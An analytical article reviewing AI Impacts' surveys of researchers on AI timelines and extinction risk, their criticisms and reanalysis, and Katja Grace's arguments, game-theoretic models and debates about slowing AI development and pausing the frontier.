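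Sundin objected that just 162 people answered that question, about 4% of those contacted. This objection overstates the problem, because AI Impacts did not show the question to most respondents. Pollsters can learn a good deal from 162 randomly chosen people if the larger group they come from is representative.

Reports on the 2023 survey made a different error. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of many guesses as researchers' collective estimate. It also described the danger as AI becoming uncontrollable, although the median for loss of control was 10%, not 5%.

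### Criticisms and replies

Grace answered the main criticisms in an AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. She drew mostly on the 2023 survey, which was larger and better documented, so her answers do not always cover the 2022 survey.

Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and speculated that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard.

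Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong concern to draw them to the survey, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is a convincing defense of the median, but a weaker defense of the mean and of the share giving at least 10%, the figure the press preferred. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, so overrepresenting them would raise both numbers.

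Mitchell was right that senior people replied less often. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But their views were similar. Among those who replied, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Grace also argued that unconcerned people could not have distorted the results by dropping out, because 95% of respondents finished the survey. In 2022, however, only 73% did, and 179 of the 738 gave no usable answer about the long-run impact of HLMI. If all 179 would have given lower numbers than everyone who answered, the true median would be the 190th-lowest of the 559 recorded answers, at about the 34th percentile. Since a quarter of the answers were zero, that could be well below 5%. Such a one-sided loss is unlikely, but the main evidence against the objection comes from the 2023 survey,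 in which few people dropped out and the median was again 5%.

The small number of answers to each question is a lesser problem. Grace explained that AI Impacts had chosen at random who saw which version, so small groups were not a sign that people had refused to answer. Random choice prevents bias but leaves noise. For a share near one half among 162 people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 8 percentage points.

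The larger groups of 2023 gave the same medians, so this reply succeeds.

The effects of wording are harder to dismiss. Dietterich complained that some questions required respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions included no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Dietterich's point applies to the question about long-run impact, but the direct questions on extinction did not require this assumption and produced similar medians. Grace added that in 2023 half of the respondents had considered everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

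All of these questions still asked for a percentage, so they could share a bias. Karger and colleagues found that members of the public estimated extinction risk to be almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubted that this explains her results, because someone who means a tiny number would probably enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Her argument is reasonable, but she cites no test of the effect on AI researchers. AI Impacts could test it by showing the same examples to half of its next sample.

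She conceded that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other catastrophes in mind.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk from AI. Grace answered that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to paying respondents. Her answer makes deliberate slanting less plausible, but a team with different concerns might still have chosen different questions.

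### Whether researchers can forecast AI

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. The 2016 survey, which included 32 specific tasks, provides some evidence about their forecasting ability. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked what AI had achieved five and a half years later. He judged that respondents had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and that ten were. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the task was feasible, 0 if not), was 0.19. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

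The score would have been worse, about 0.26 or 0.27, if respondents had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or two-thirds as long. But a forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored about 0.21. The researchers predicted the overall pace well but were only slightly better than this forecaster at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore also cautioned that success over five years may not carry over to longer forecasts.

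Nobody can check the accuracy of the extinction estimates, and other forecasters disagree with them. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

In her FAQ, Grace argued that even rough guesses disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that policymakers have to rely on someone's guesses anyway. She did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. Her first argument succeeds, because it depends only on respondents reporting their opinions honestly. The second is a reason to consider the results, but not to treat 5% as a measured risk.

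### The 2023 survey and its reanalysis

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, offering $50 to each participant and inviting authors from six publication venues. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of working addresses. ChatGPT had appeared since the previous round, and the aggregate date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The wider choice of venues does not explain the change, since authors from the original two conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

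In December 2024, AI Impacts posted Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Adamczewski objected to the gamma curves because a curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent had put the chance of the event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the curves with ones that matched every answer still made little difference to the average.

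His other changes had a larger effect. He gave equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations, and took the median of respondents' curves at each date instead of the mean. The resulting forecast gave automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was unsure whether the median was better than the mean, but more confident about combining the two questions. He found seven academic works that quoted a date from either question, and six of them gave only the date for HLMI. Combining the questions prevents readers from picking the date they like, but 2073 is still a compromise between contradictory answers.

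Grace wrote in a July 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon. However, AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

### Task forecasts and late 2026

In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build from scratch a website that handles payments, and to fine-tune an existing language model to improve its score on a benchmark. As of late 2026, AI agents can do both, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

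Forecasts about creative work are harder to judge because their dates have not arrived. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported an even chance that AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a particular artist within about four years (around 2027), and an even chance that it could write a bestseller within about seven (around 2030).

The forecast for mathematics looks far too late. AI Impacts asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected this about 20 years after an AI-written bestseller, or around 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026, more than two decades before the forecast date. The survey's wording excludes human guidance, so a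 proof found with a person's help would not strictly count. The proof is also weak evidence about the date of HLMI, which requires machines that can wire a house or perform surgery better and more cheaply than people.

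## The case for slowing down AI: Grace's 2022 essay and 2023 Time article

Many of the researchers in the 2022 survey thought AI might end in catastrophe. A few months after the survey closed, Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, considered what people with that fear should do about it. People worried about AI had spent well over a decade trying to design a safe superhuman machine, yet many of them thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Grace wanted them to apply the same standard of ambition to both projects. She guessed that some attempts to slow AI would be worthwhile, but she was nearly undecided, and mainly asked people to think about the idea before rejecting it.

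Grace uses "slowing down AI" to mean three things. Progress could slow overall, for example because funding fell. Researchers and money could move from riskier work, such as very large models, to other projects. Or developers could halt a category of work until they were confident it was safe, which might mean never resuming it. One commenter objected that the essay's examples were too varied and would have reserved the phrase for slowing improvement in AI's capabilities. The distinction matters for the argument because evidence that companies can agree on safety practices does not show that anyone can stop them from training larger models.

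The writer Scott Alexander had described the situation four months earlier, in a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio. He imagined oil companies and environmental activists belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. Grace summarized his reasons against a more hostile approach, which were that it would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, that coordinating the whole world looked extremely difficult, and that it would antagonize AI researchers whose goodwill helps safety.

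### Restraint, coordination and delay

Grace argued, in line with AI Impacts' case studies, that people often hold back valuable technologies. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. In another, many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, though they have no explicit agreement to avoid them and the technologies might make them more competitive. She also argued that economic pressure can be weaker than it looks. Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

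In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace described a case in which scientists restrained themselves. In the 1970s, some biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, until a colleague realized that the altered bacteria might spread from person to person. Scientists paused a class of experiments, over the objections of many in the field. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, they set precautions for each class of research and ruled out the most dangerous one. Grace did not know how dangerous the experiments had been.

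A commenter on the essay pointed out that societies had restrained nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons. Rules on AI could likewise stop useful products without restricting military projects. This is a serious problem for the historical argument, since rivalry between states is why people doubt that anyone can slow AI, and most of Grace's examples involve little of it.

She answered that coordination need not be a world treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without any agreement to do so, because nobody gains by eating it. If powerful AI would probably kill its builders, accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. Social norms can also stop people from doing things they have an incentive to do. For example, many people find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones, but hardly anyone wears them on the street. Countries might also pass similar laws separately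 because they face the same danger.

Another commenter argued that the comparison with sand is weak because developers usually choose whether to build a machine slightly better than the last, rather than whether to build one that kills everyone. Each step usually benefits them, and nobody knows which one will be fatal. Even if 99 companies stop, one that thinks the next step is safe can still take it. Good information would therefore have to include which step is dangerous, and even the experts don't know that.

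Some of Grace's opponents thought all this effort would delay AI by a couple of years at most. She replied that even one year gives humanity eight billion person-years to improve its chances, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. A first year of delay could also lead to more, because relations between countries might improve and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did about Covid-19 in February 2020. She also observed that regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two.

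This argument assumes that safety work continues during the delay. Grace thought even ignorant regulators could slow AI, because it takes less understanding to obstruct a complicated activity than to make it run well. But a commenter on *we can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration*, a LessWrong post, argued that red tape would also slow safety research, perhaps disproportionately. Both could be right. The less precisely a rule targets dangerous work, the more likely it is to slow safety research, which needs the extra time.

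Others preferred to prepare for slowing down later, when the danger would be clearer and safety researchers would have more advanced systems to study. Grace thought either timing could be better. In the interview, she added that an early attempt would provide practice and that restraint is probably easier before particular people stand to make fortunes the following year.

### Whether AI is an arms race

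The most common objection was that a country or company that slowed down would lose to a rival. Grace answered with a series of simple games. Two sides each own 10 units and choose whether to give up 1 to build. If only one side builds, it takes the other's 10 units. With no risk of disaster, this is an arms race in which each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. She then added a chance that building by either side causes a disaster in which both lose 10 units.

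| Chance of disaster | Both build | Only one builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("arms race") | −1 each | Builder +9, other −10 | 0 each |
| 50% | −6 each | Builder −1, other −10 | 0 each |
| 100% ("suicide race") | −11 each | Builder −11, other −10 | 0 each |

At 50%, each side should match the other. If the rival builds, a side loses 6 units by building and 10 by refraining. If the rival refrains, it loses 1 unit by building and nothing by refraining.

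The essay works out only these cases, but the same rules give an answer for any chance of disaster p. A side that builds alone can expect

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p,

which is better than the 0 from refraining if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, a side that joins in can expect −1 − 10p. A side that refrains loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster, so joining in is better if p is below 90%. Building is therefore always the best choice below 45% and never the best choice above 90%. In between, each side should do what the other does.

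Mutual restraint is fragile even in that middle range. At a 50% chance of disaster, a side does better by building if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will build. Suspicion could therefore easily start a race that neither side wants, which supports Grace's emphasis on communication.

Most researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the risk far below 45%, so on these numbers they would face an ordinary arms race. But Grace made the numbers up, and they make human extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a lone builder expects 9 − 110p, and building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. If it did, joining a race could be a mistake at much lower risks. For example, if one builder creates a 30% risk and disaster means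 a loss of 100 units, joining is worthwhile only if it raises the risk by less than six percentage points.

The games also leave out the benefits of AI, and many disputes about racing are about how good or bad AI will be. A commenter argued that policymakers and researchers expected much more good from it than Grace's payoffs implied, and that rival governments feared each other more. If survivors each gained 5 units whenever anyone built AI, the outcome would be better if both sides built it than if neither did, at any risk below about 27%.

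### When safety work helps a rival

Grace also offered a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, the work that makes AI more powerful. Work on capabilities raises a side's chance of finishing first, and some of its safety work also benefits its rival. She chose an example that she thought would sound like a clear case for racing:

- An unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
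- The rival does no safety work. Even with a safe system, it has a 5% chance of ending up with a poor result, while one's own side would reliably get the best one.
- Putting all one's effort into safety cuts one's chance of winning from 50% to zero.
- Half of one's safety work carries over to the rival.

The best strategy in the model is still to put everything into safety. A simplified calculation shows why. Count the best future as 1 and everything else as 0, so that an unsafe system is worth 0.86 in one's own hands and 5% less in the rival's. If both sides race, the expected value is

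0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84.

If one's own side works only on safety, the rival always wins, but with a system halfway between unsafe and safe:

0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88.

The result depends on the carry-over. Without it, the careful side would merely hand victory to a rival with an unsafe system. The result also depends on how good the rival's success would be. In the simplified calculation, full caution beats all-out racing only if a good outcome under the rival is worth more than 86% of one under one's own side. Grace suspected that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Friends she argued with replied that a foolish winner might lock in its values permanently. Someone who agrees with them can accept the structure of her model and still want to race. Grace admitted that her models probably weren't very good, and claimed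 only that the right speed depends on many uncertain quantities.

### Overhang

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that slowing AI would increase overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a delay. If a worldwide ban stopped AI progress for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train systems with far more computing power than before as soon as the ban ended. Progress might then come in a burst, leaving researchers and governments less time to adjust to each new level of ability. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace accepted the related point that it could be worse to hold back AI's effects on the world while the underlying technology kept improving.

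A year after Grace's essay, AI Impacts published *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023). Heninger searched the data from the discontinuities investigation and a database of 135 records of technologies' costs and production. He looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then a burst of growth back to the old trend. He found no good example.

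Land speed records came closest. They stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and significant progress did not resume until 1963, when a car first took the record with a jet engine, which aircraft makers had developed in the meantime. Very fast gains followed for two years and then stopped, without quite returning the record to its earlier trend. Heninger noted that few people had spent much on these records. If the records had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner and made the growth smoother.

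He suggested several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and even a temporary ban drives away investors and talented people. A ban on AI progress would also reduce demand for AI chips, which would slow their improvement. He thought overhang was possible after a pause, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleship building between the world wars, as an example. The treaty ended in 1936, and the American navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Heninger replied that these data appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten in places, and that a navy's size mostly reflects how much its country chooses to spend on it. Another participant agreed that the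 growth in aircraft carriers was due to the war rather than the end of the treaty. Heninger's reply is a good answer to the question of how technologies behave, but it is less reassuring for AI policy, because the kind of rivalry that ends a pause could also bring a surge of spending.

Another reader of the AI Impacts study suggested that AI might be unusual. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, but progress in AI might be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Falling demand for chips would weaken this effect but not remove it, because the most common type of AI chip has other buyers. The jet cars fit this worry, since their engines improved for reasons unrelated to cars. Heninger's search makes overhang a poor default assumption, but it cannot rule out overhang for AI.

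### Careful developers, allies and honest debate

Shah also feared that a slowdown would mostly restrain careful developers. The public might demand limits on companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. The resulting rules might apply to companies that use the term and employ safety teams, but not to companies that dismiss the risk and claim to be building only tools.

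Grace replied that a careful winner is no help unless it knows how to make its system safe. That is persuasive if nobody is close to a solution, but if safety takes only moderate extra effort, it matters a great deal who leads. She also argued that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down. In the interview she raised what she called a wild proposal, that the United States slow down alone. Giving up a lead would be a sacrifice, so it might convince China that the Americans believed in the danger.

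*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason to think that slowing down in the US need not hand the lead to China. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones (distillation), and can steal American algorithms and models. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. This argument holds only as long as Chinese developers depend on American work.

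Grace shared some of the worry about careful companies. In 2023 she signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a pause on training the largest AI systems. She acknowledged that a pause of only six months might shrink the leaders' advantage and speed up the race afterward, but she expected a short pause to make a longer one more likely.

Several people warned that advocating a slowdown could harm relations with AI researchers. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and make researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace answered that many researchers were themselves worried about AI, and that people outside the AI safety community could campaign. She granted that AI developers might retaliate but objected to calling advocacy a betrayal, arguing that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world.

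Later events support Grace on this point. Lifland and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The letter asked for the means to control the pace rather than an immediate slowdown, so it shows only that safety advocates and people who build AI are no longer entirely divided on the subject.

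A reviewer on LessWrong ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 and agreed with most of its arguments, but worried about how advocacy affects advocates. The reviewer recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time the essay appeared, but thought much of the campaigning since then had relied on rhetoric. The reviewer considered technology the main source of human success, and argued that complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation would justify opposing a large share of it. Advocates also felt pressure, in the reviewer's view, to ally with people who cared little about existential risk, and allies tend to adopt each other's beliefs.

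Grace does not answer this well in the essay. She even counts poorly informed opposition as useful, noting that people did not need to understand genetic engineering to impede it. Such opposition may be enough to slow a technology down, but a movement that succeeds this way will find it harder to decide which AI work to allow.

### The Time article and the Trojan horse

Time published Grace's article *AI Is Not an Arms Race* on May 31, 2023, the day after hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The article kept the essay's case against racing but left out its list of technologies held back and its argument for buying time. It also replaced the essay's games and their payoffs with a list of what the right speed depends on, including how much safety a slower pace buys, how much one party's safety work protects everyone, and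 whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

Grace's new analogy was a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everybody could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint for fear that another, Bob, will sprint with less care. The analogy conveys the shared danger well, since anyone who breaks the ice drowns the others too. It also depends on there being enough riches for everyone who arrives, which people who fear a rival's victory deny.

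The article also distinguished the interests of AI developers from those of society. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care very much. The companies can therefore be in a real arms race that endangers everybody else for no benefit. This corrects the essay's comparison with eating sand, which assumed that builders had good reason to stop. If the companies would gain from racing, better information will not be enough to stop them, and governments or the public will have to restrain them. Grace therefore warned against letting the companies decide.

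The idea of an AI race persisted, and Grace (2026) objected to it again in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Many people are trying to build AI as fast as they can, but that does not mean it is in their interest, just as champions could play chess furiously at an event that only gave prizes for checkers. The distinction matters because companies use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others, and because coordination looks hopeless if rivals seem bound to continue. She imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy would get one first, though nobody knew whether the horses contained treasure or soldiers.

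The Trojan horse image separates behavior from incentives more clearly than the thin ice does, but it makes caution look too easy. Soldiers hidden in one city's horse might leave other cities unharmed, whereas a rival's AI could destroy everyone. In the middle range of Grace's game, a side that knows its rival will build does better by building too, even if the rival is making a mistake. Grace had conceded in her 2022 essay that restraint may not make sense against an opponent who is mistaken and racing anyway, unless the two sides can talk.

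Some members of the US Congress have since proposed measures that go well beyond her request for serious thought. In March 2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presented a moratorium on AI data centers as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar that has not become law, would ban AI that can match human thinking across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules.
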